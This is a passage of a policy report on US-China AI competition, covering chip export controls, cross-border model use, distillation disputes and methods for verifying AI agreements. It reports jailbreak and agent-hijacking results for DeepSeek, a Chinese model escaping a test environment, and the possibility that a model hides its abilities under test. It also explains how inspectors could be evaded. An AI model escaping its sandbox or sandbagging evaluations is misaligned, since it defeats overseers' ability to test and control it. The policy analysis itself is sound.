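But some texts that demanded very little still failed to win both governments' support. China did not join the statement at Seoul. China signed the declaration of a Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States refused to, and neither has joined the Paris Call. Governments also care about who wrote a text and what signing it would suggest. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong, an AI governance specialist at Fudan University, supports exchanging methods for evaluating models but says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". SC 42 has an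 advantage here because Chinese experts help draft its standards and can vote on them.

A process standard can be useful even though it is easy to accept. British inspectors learned a good deal about Huawei's competence from the way it built its software. Similarly, an auditor learns something about a laboratory's competence if it has no record of which version of a model it tested. Records also help investigators after an accident, but they are poor evidence of good intentions because a laboratory that planned to cheat could still keep excellent files.

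Companies and governments have also accepted stricter rules than those in ISO/IEC 42001. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below a limit, which each company sets for itself. The Chinese standard has numerical pass marks, which the Chinese state sets for services in China. The two governments have not accepted a limit that a foreign body sets or a foreign laboratory tests.

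SC 42 could ask for more and still let each government choose its own pass mark. A revised ISO/IEC 42001 might require frontier developers to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and to publish the version tested, the method and the uncertainty in the result. American and Chinese developers would then at least be measuring the same thing, although a developer could still report a test it never ran.

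## 2022 to 2026: how far AI has divided into separate blocs

A government that rejects a rival's safety tests may also refuse to buy the rival's chips and models, or to sell its own. By December 2026 the United States and China had separated most in hardware. They had separated much less in models, and many American companies were running Chinese ones.

### What "incompatible" means for AI

AI models rarely fail the way a phone does when it uses the wrong radio protocol and can't connect. An open-weight model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and engineers can adapt it to almost any computer with enough memory. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on two kinds of chip from Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market. DeepSeek-V4 also works on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*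 (2026).

The barriers are therefore mostly legal and political, and they differ from one part of the industry to another.

| Part of the industry | Position in late 2026 | What still crosses the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Increasingly separate | Second-tier Nvidia chips, under licence |
| Programming software for chips | Separate at the lowest level | Common tools that hide many of the differences |
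| Cloud computing | Overlapping, with new limits | Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries |
| Open-weight models | Largely shared | American companies build products on Chinese models |
| Closed American models | Officially unavailable to Chinese developers | Access through proxies |
| Test results | Mostly separate | Public benchmarks that anyone can run |
| Offers to other countries | Overlapping | Many governments deal with both sides |

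### Chips and their software

In October 2022 the United States banned exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. The ban's purpose resembled CoCom's, but this time Washington acted first and brought in allies later. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese companies responded to this and earlier curbs by buying second-hand chipmaking machines, importing Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies, and training models in South-East Asian data centres.

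The United States expanded the controls, then withdrew some of them. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added certain types of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. A month later, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) went much further, creating a worldwide licensing system for chips and a new control on the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

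In 2026 Washington also began to license sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. By May it had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies, each for up to 75,000 chips. Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its analysis later that month. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" from China (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, 2026). He thought Chinese companies were trying to develop their own chips but were "probably many years behind". Fudan University puts more of the blame on American conditions, which include paying the US government a share of the revenue.

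The United States is no longer the only country holding back the AI chip trade with China. Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41 percent of shipments within China in 2025, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from over 20 percent to about 5 percent. The shipment figure doesn't show how much computing those chips can do, and foreign suppliers still had up to 59 percent of the market. Chinese commentators predict that further American curbs will speed up China's self-sufficiency.

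Programming software adds a technical barrier. Engineers get the best performance from Nvidia's chips by writing for CUDA, the company's own programming system, while Huawei's is called CANN. Code tuned for one needs rewriting for the other. Most AI researchers work with higher-level tools such as PyTorch, which handle many of the differences, so a developer can support both chips with extra work. Small differences in arithmetic between the chips could still change some of a model's answers, so a shared test standard should probably require testers to report their hardware.

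### The fear of hidden functions

Chinese officials have also worried that American chips could be used against their owners. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for sale in China under American export controls. The US government blocked its sale there in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chips that reveal their location, and claimed that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

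The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. One method is to time a message between the chip and a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

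This check does not require the ability to switch the chip off. But a Chinese buyer can't easily find out what else the chip's internal software can do, and Britain had the same problem with Huawei. Under the H200 licences, the chips must pass through the United States for testing, and Fudan University reports that this heightened Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors.

The suspicion may have been sincere, but it also suited a government that wanted customers for Chinese chips. Either motive could explain the low H200 orders.

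### Renting American chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent time on one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new limits as a way to stop companies from avoiding the export controls by renting chips abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies.

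Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H200s, around 1 percent of what one approved Chinese company could buy directly. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

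The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Washington says there is a high risk that chips sent to these countries will end up in China. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

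The day after the rule took effect, Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed". It was too early to measure that, since existing data centres still had almost three months to apply.

### Chinese models in American products

Chinese models face fewer barriers in the United States than American chips do in China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used, mainly because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American models. Much of this use is hard to trace, because a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and pass it on inside another product.

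Some models are much more popular than others. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. But Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had less than 5 percent as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, according to CAISI.

Some governments have restricted the official use of Chinese models. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and members of the US Congress proposed a similar ban. Most private companies can still choose whether to use Chinese models under these measures. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that the United States should neither ban advanced Chinese models nor ignore their risks to national security.

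The House committees compare the spread of these models to that of Huawei's equipment, which became expensive to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. A renamed model is harder to find than a base station, but the committees estimate that replacing a model can take months, while Britain gave operators more than seven years to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks.

China could also start closing this layer. The committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and some Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If Beijing did so, anyone with an older model could keep using it but would not receive newer ones.

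### The accusation of theft

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, connects American and Chinese models but adds to the distrust between the two governments. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. American companies restrict access from China, but the agencies described a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" that gets around the restrictions. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice.

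The advisory says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't disprove the broader accusation, but it gives Beijing a reason to question the evidence.

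China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry had given a similar answer in July, after American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, but that answer made two claims that are hard to reconcile. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

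The two governments also disagree about what counts as theft. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its scale and to the breach of companies' terms of use. American export controls may have encouraged distillation. Asia Times argues that Chinese developers turned to it to avoid using expensive chips.

The agencies' proposed defence could cause further distrust. They advise American companies that suspect malicious distillation to "subtly alter responses" so that the copied answers are less useful. A company may reasonably protect its product this way, but a wrongly suspected customer could receive worse answers without knowing, and a Chinese researcher testing an American model for safety could not be sure of seeing its normal behaviour. Soviet engineers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when the United States passed them faulty designs.

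### Tests that the other side rejects

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models contain useful measurements, but the agency has a stake in the competition. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The American models it tested answered 8 percent. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task.

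The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and a sign that "American AI dominates". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped they would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A Chinese developer could accept all the figures as accurate and still conclude that cooperating with CAISI would help its competitors.

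The two sides also disagree about capability. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI estimates a model's ability from the tasks it completes, much as an exam estimates a student's ability from the questions they answer correctly. The gap between models depends heavily on the test. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's private software test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

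CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test. Both are good reasons to take its findings seriously, but DeepSeek can't check whether the private test questions are fair.

Outside testers can settle some of these disputes. CAISI found in 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers were heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. For the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of political questions about China to models from several countries. Some Chinese models gave answers that criticised the Chinese government, including one from Z.ai whose answer plainly stated that China violates human rights. It is therefore wrong to claim that all Chinese models repeat official positions, even if many do so on some subjects.

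Chinese commentators often reject the purpose of American risk assessments as well as their findings. In one report, the think tank CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese AI release. The Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* translated the report and told readers that the ultimate purpose of its list of threats was to lobby for suppressing China.

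### Rival offers to other countries

Each government wants other countries to adopt its technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose "full-stack" packages that include chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and the government would help finance and promote the packages it chose. A country that bought a whole package would probably find it harder to switch suppliers than one that bought only chips.

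Three days after Trump's order, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. At the city's annual AI conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones. In November Xi Jinping urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Low prices help China's case, with Chinese models selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones, according to the CNAS report.

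These offers have not yet produced two blocs in the strict sense, which would also exclude each other's suppliers. The groups are still loose. Singapore signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI, in December 2025, but eleven months later Washington put Singapore on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. Such countries could respond to the new licences by using American-owned data centres, which are exempt, or by buying Chinese chips. Congress may press for a clearer split. In 2026 a House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill that aims to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

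Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the November summit in Shenzhen did not resolve the disputes over chips and export controls. Bessent said afterwards that the United States wanted to "de-risk" its economic relationship with China rather than decouple.

### How division can reduce safety

Strict American rules do little to stop an attacker who can instead use a comparable Chinese model with weaker safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, but anyone can download the Moonshot model, and it refused none of the institute's cyber tasks, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

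The House committees describe a possible example, in which attackers breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that used a DeepSeek model. Nobody has measured how many attackers choose Chinese models because American ones refuse to help. Most ordinary customers seem to choose Chinese models for their price and flexibility. A developer in either country can release an open-weight model with weak safeguards, so political division is only part of the problem. But without a shared standard, neither government can point to a rule that the other has accepted.

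Duplicated testing is a smaller concern. It takes up the time of scarce experts, and a company that wants to sell in both countries may have to pass two tests for the same danger. But a second test can also catch mistakes in the first, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 caught mistakes in claims about the model's capability. Some duplication is therefore worth keeping even if the two countries adopt a common method.

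The lack of shared incident reports may matter more. Frontier Security, an American security company, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for cyber tests, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). American companies had reported similar failures with their own models, so developers in both countries evidently faced the same problem and could have learned from each other's cases. The public learned of this incident through the press. The number of serious incidents that are never shared between the two countries is unknown, partly because Chinese developers publish safety results for so few of their models, as China Economic Review reported.

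### The case for separation

Keeping the two industries apart could also make people safer. Restrictions on chips and closed models may delay dangerous capabilities and give defenders time to prepare. In July 2026, American and British testers ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward turning a software flaw into a working attack. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

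In some areas, that lead did not last long. The British result for Kimi K3.1 Pro came less than five months later, though on a different test. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, the maker of Mythos Preview had considered it too dangerous for general release. A five-month delay still helps a bank that needs to repair its software. But these comparisons don't show how much of the delay export controls caused, or whether Chinese developers would have been behind anyway.

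Separation can also stop one flaw from spreading everywhere. Suppose any widely used model has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that its testers missed. If the whole world uses one model, the risk that everyone has the flaw is 10 percent. If two blocs use different models and the chances are independent, the risk that both models are flawed falls to 1 percent, but the risk that at least one is flawed rises to 19 percent.

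Whether separation helps therefore depends on the harm. Two models are better than one if the main fear is that every hospital and power company will fail at the same time, but worse if a single flawed model could help someone start a pandemic, because the disease would spread to both blocs.

American and Chinese AI systems are also unlikely to fail independently. A Chinese model trained on an American model's answers may copy some of its mistakes, and American companies that build on Chinese models inherit any flaws in them. The present arrangement may therefore provide little of the protection expected from separation, while distrust still makes it harder for the two countries to warn each other.

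## 2024 to 2026: proposals for sharing safety work and checking compliance without trust

The United States and China could still share safety work that reveals little to a rival. For more demanding commitments, such as a promise to test every frontier model before release, they could check each other's compliance instead of relying on trust. Researchers have studied both ideas closely since 2024 but have had few chances to try them.

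### Which safety work is easiest to share

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out in detail which safety research rivals can share. The 22 researchers, most of them at British and American institutions, considered four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or it might help the rival more than the state that shares. It might expose secrets, since a study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure may require officials to describe that infrastructure. It might also give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor.

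They graded four areas of work against each risk: protocols (written procedures, such as a company's safety framework), verification (methods for confirming a claim about a model or its training), evaluations (tests of what models can do), and infrastructure (shared software and computing facilities).

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
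| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are rated highest because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification also rates well because a method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not make anyone's model more capable, and the two governments can agree beforehand which facts it will confirm. But engineers need to know the hardware well to design such a method, and they may discover its weaknesses.

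Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A government could train a dangerous model on a computing cluster it shares with a rival for safety research, although the rival would be more likely to notice than if the training happened elsewhere. Evaluations are difficult mainly because tests of weapons-related skills draw on secret knowledge.

The grades hide much variation within each area. For example, testing how well a model handles different languages gives away very little, and testers in several countries already use the same evaluation software. Protocols can be sensitive. Two governments could agree on general rules for protecting a model's weights from theft, but no laboratory would want to describe its own defences.

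These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often joint research leaks secrets or how much a shared test improves a rival's model. Every grade falls between minimal and moderate, so a small disagreement could change the ranking. No author worked at a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might have worried more about protocols that the US government could use to hold back Chinese companies. Bucknall and colleagues also did not assess the benefits of cooperation, and protocols may be the easiest work to share partly because they make the least difference.

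American and Chinese scientists already work together despite the rivalry. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. Neither government stopped this work, but that doesn't show it was harmless.

### RAND's case for avoiding technical help

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, favouring cooperation on risk-management protocols and incident reporting over technical help because safety research often has other uses. For example, a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can also help train that skill. Research on the inner workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips, including Chinese developers under American export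 controls.

Technical help could also increase danger by making AI more reliable, because an army that trusts its AI more may use it for more dangerous tasks. American officials similarly feared that permissive action links would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons readier to fire.

One objection is that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. American laboratories had a lead of roughly that length in some areas in 2026, so the disagreement is mostly about how much such a lead matters.

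The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing it.

In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment took a different view of technical exchange, counting methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens, among the most valuable things the two countries could share. This seems the better advice for biological risks, because a Chinese laboratory that never tests for them can hurt Americans, and explaining in general terms how to run a test reveals much less than sharing its questions. RAND's caution is more persuasive for research on how models work, where officials can't easily predict how a rival will use the results.

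### Four risks applied to one definition

Nearly everyone who writes about this cooperation proposes a shared definition of an "AI incident." The definition became a more practical matter in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Negotiators could, for example, define an incident as an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, helps someone attempt it, or acts outside the limits its operator has set.

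This wording would not advance anyone's capabilities, because it contains no technique, and it would not help one side much more than the other. China might even give more than it received, since its regulators have more experience deciding what companies must report.

Revealing secrets is a greater concern, though mainly once reports begin. If a laboratory reports that its model escaped from a test environment, the rival learns that the model can do this and perhaps how the laboratory's defences failed. The negotiations could also reveal secrets, because an official who insists on including an unusual kind of accident may lead the other side to guess that one has already happened.

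A state might press for a definition of an incident that leaves out its own likely failures, or one that includes a broad category, such as harmful content, under which political speech would count as an incident. It might also attack a weakness that the other side has reported but not yet repaired. Negotiators could reduce this danger by requiring states to report only the type and severity of an incident at first, and the technical details after the repair.

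The definition therefore does almost as well as Bucknall and colleagues' grades suggest, but a reporting system built on it is harder to achieve. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a structure for such a system, with separate groups for different subjects and a joint review after each incident. The proposal adapts the format of an existing maritime safety agreement between the U.S. and Chinese militaries. A government could still choose not to report an incident, however good the definition is.

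### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet nuclear scientists faced a similar problem. In 1974 their governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. More than a decade later neither had ratified it, because they disagreed about how to verify the limit. Foreign seismometers could detect an explosion, but the strength of the tremors depends on the local rock as well as the size of the bomb.

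In 1987 senior specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. The two sides decided to try out their measuring methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The Americans set off a nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets set off one at their test site near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. American and Soviet scientists measured both explosions side by side. Both teams brought their own equipment to both sites, according to the center's *Lab-to-Lab*.

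The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened. Scientists could calculate the size of the explosion from the speed of the shock wave. On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The statement was partly advocacy, since Washington wanted Moscow to accept the method for routine use. Still, the comparison helped negotiators agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

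Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result of the experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, recalled that the two sides built trust step by step as they worked. These recollections support the view that checking compliance can create trust as well as replace it. But relations had already improved after Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and without that improvement the experiment might never have taken place.

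The case is an imperfect model for AI. The host could not easily fake a nuclear explosion, both teams knew when and where it would happen, and they wanted to measure one number. An AI training run can last for months inside an ordinary-looking building, and inspectors may need to know which model it produced and how that model behaves. The experiment also compared only honest measurements, so it did not test whether either side would notice cheating.

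### What the host and the inspector fear

The host fears that an inspection will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host will fake the readings. Reducing one fear usually increases the other. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. But a tool that could read everything might also copy the model. If the host supplies the readings, the inspector has to trust that they are accurate.

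The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own for the visitors to use. Both sides therefore knew the limits of what the sensors could record. These rules did not stop the United States from leaving the treaty in 2020, or Russia in 2021, as relations worsened.

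Governments could also make inspections less intrusive before they agree to any. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Inspectors would then see less of what the host wants to hide. A country could do this alone, whatever it thinks of its rival's intentions.

### Audits whose results can be proved

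Suppose China wants proof that an American laboratory's model scored below an agreed danger level on a Chinese biology test. The laboratory will not hand over its model, and China will not reveal its questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement that could protect both the model and the questions.

The laboratory first runs the model's file through a public formula that produces a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, and gives this string to the Chinese government. In practice nobody can find a different file that produces the same string, so the laboratory can't later substitute another model without being caught. Equipment that both countries have inspected would record matching strings when the model runs in the laboratory's data centre. This would connect the model that China tests with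 the one the laboratory uses.

The laboratory then sends its encrypted model, and China sends its encrypted questions, to a neutral data centre that the two countries built and guard together. The computers there check that the model matches the string, run the test and release only the score.

Recent Nvidia chips already offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the computer's operator and can certify which program ran. It currently works on a limited scale for data that is not very sensitive. Rival states would also have to trust the chip itself, but Harack and colleagues explain that inspectors cannot check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors.

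They therefore suggest a second approach, in which separate devices are attached to a data centre's network cables. These devices don't need advanced chips, so the two countries could make them together in older factories or test them thoroughly. Harack and colleagues think that, with a focused effort, such devices might be designed and installed in as little as several months. But they say the cost and difficulty of using them at scale remain uncertain, and they list a plan for the neutral data centre among the research still to do.

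Even a perfect proof would confirm only that the model received the score, and a model that recognised the test might have hidden its abilities. The laboratory might also suspect that the secret Chinese test had another purpose, such as extracting information about the model. Designers of encryption standards face similar suspicions and can answer many of them by publishing their reasoning, but China cannot publish the questions. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations", methods for showing that a private test measures what its owner claims, though they do not expect these to be perfect.

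### Accounting for computing power

A provable audit covers only the model that the laboratory presents, and the laboratory may have trained another that it has not disclosed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking the computing that a state declares from making sure that the state has declared all of it.

Compute accounting checks whether a known data centre has declared its large jobs accurately and completely. The operator declares every large job, and inspectors repeat small parts of those jobs on computers they trust to see whether they get the same results. The inspectors also add up the computing that the declared jobs required and compare it with how much the data centre appears to have done, judging by its power use and other measurements. If the declared total is well below that estimate, somebody may have run a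 secret job.

Errors in measuring chip use can hide a lot of computation. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an Nvidia H100), would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at full speed, but real jobs use only part of a chip's capacity. If the chips run at 45 percent, the operator declares jobs that would keep them at 35 percent, and inspectors cannot tell the two figures apart, the operator can hide about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 22 percent of the data centre's total.

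A gap of that size would defeat some of the stricter proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training. They made verification central because the parties would not trust each other. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but the operator in the example could hide more than twice that many.

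Inspectors could narrow the gap with better estimates of how hard the chips should be working, but Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Repeating a job is also an imperfect check. Small differences in arithmetic can change the result even when the operator is honest, and a dishonest operator could design data and code to pass the check.

Another way to collect evidence is to monitor the data that passes between a cluster of computers and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method of recording all of this data without using any processor that both sides would have to trust. Inspectors could use the records in other checks, such as rerunning a declared job. The records would not reveal a data centre that the inspectors did not know about.

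Because every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent kinds of checking. Three use technology in the chips, on the network cables, and in sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. If three independent checks each miss a violation half the time, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But a government that frightens whistleblowers into silence can also coach its staff before interviews, so the human checks in particular may fail together.

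### How ready the methods are

Physical inspection is the most familiar method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Based on this paper and the other proposals, the main methods compare roughly as follows.

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of a violation | Usable soon, with unknown reliability |
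| Physical inspection | Whether a site contains the declared hardware | Usable now, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Provable audits | Whether a particular model earned a particular score | Limited scale, for less sensitive data |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared jobs explain a site's computing | Early pilots, with several unsolved problems |
| New security features in chips | Which jobs a chip has run | Several years away |

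The most reliable methods are therefore mostly the least ready. Scher and Thiergart think low-tech methods are likely to be critical if governments need verification soon. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious work. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, though they stress that many of the technologies still need to be built or properly tested against attack.

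Some of that work has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo's mid-2026 account of its own projects, describes a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats the model's calculations. Lucid Computing has set up a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Such tests are better evidence than an inventor's own demonstration, although a friendly attacker may not try everything a hostile state would.

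Neither pilot settles who should build the final tools. The American and Chinese governments would each be suspicious of a system built by the other. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the two countries should cooperate on as many layers of the technology as possible, because each layer depends on the ones below it. Making the code public would let both sides check it for backdoors, but each would still need its own experts to examine the hardware.

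Interest in such tools grew in 2026. In May more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In July over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wanted tools that could show whether a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules, Fortune (2026) reported. In August the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

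Chinese scholars have also joined the discussion. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, at Tsinghua University, argues for tests that outsiders can repeat and records that reveal any tampering. Dong notes that cryptography can already prove that an event took place without disclosing a model's weights or data. According to Xiao, many Chinese diplomats have instead held that trust must come before cooperation.

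Chinese and Western researchers also published a joint study on 24 November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It turns broad goals into specific claims that can be checked, then compares three approaches, based on human oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and companies. Neither government is committed to the proposals, but the study shows that researchers from both sides can at least describe the problem in the same terms.

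### Inspecting a sample of data centres

Inspectors may not have to visit every site. Suppose a country declares 20 data centres, and two of them break the rules. If inspectors choose five at random, the chance that they miss both violators is

(18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) × (15/17) × (14/16) ≈ 0.55

They therefore have about a 45 percent chance of visiting at least one. The table shows how this changes with the number of inspections and violators.

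| Data centres inspected | Chance of finding a violator if there are two | Chance if there is one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 76% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 80% |

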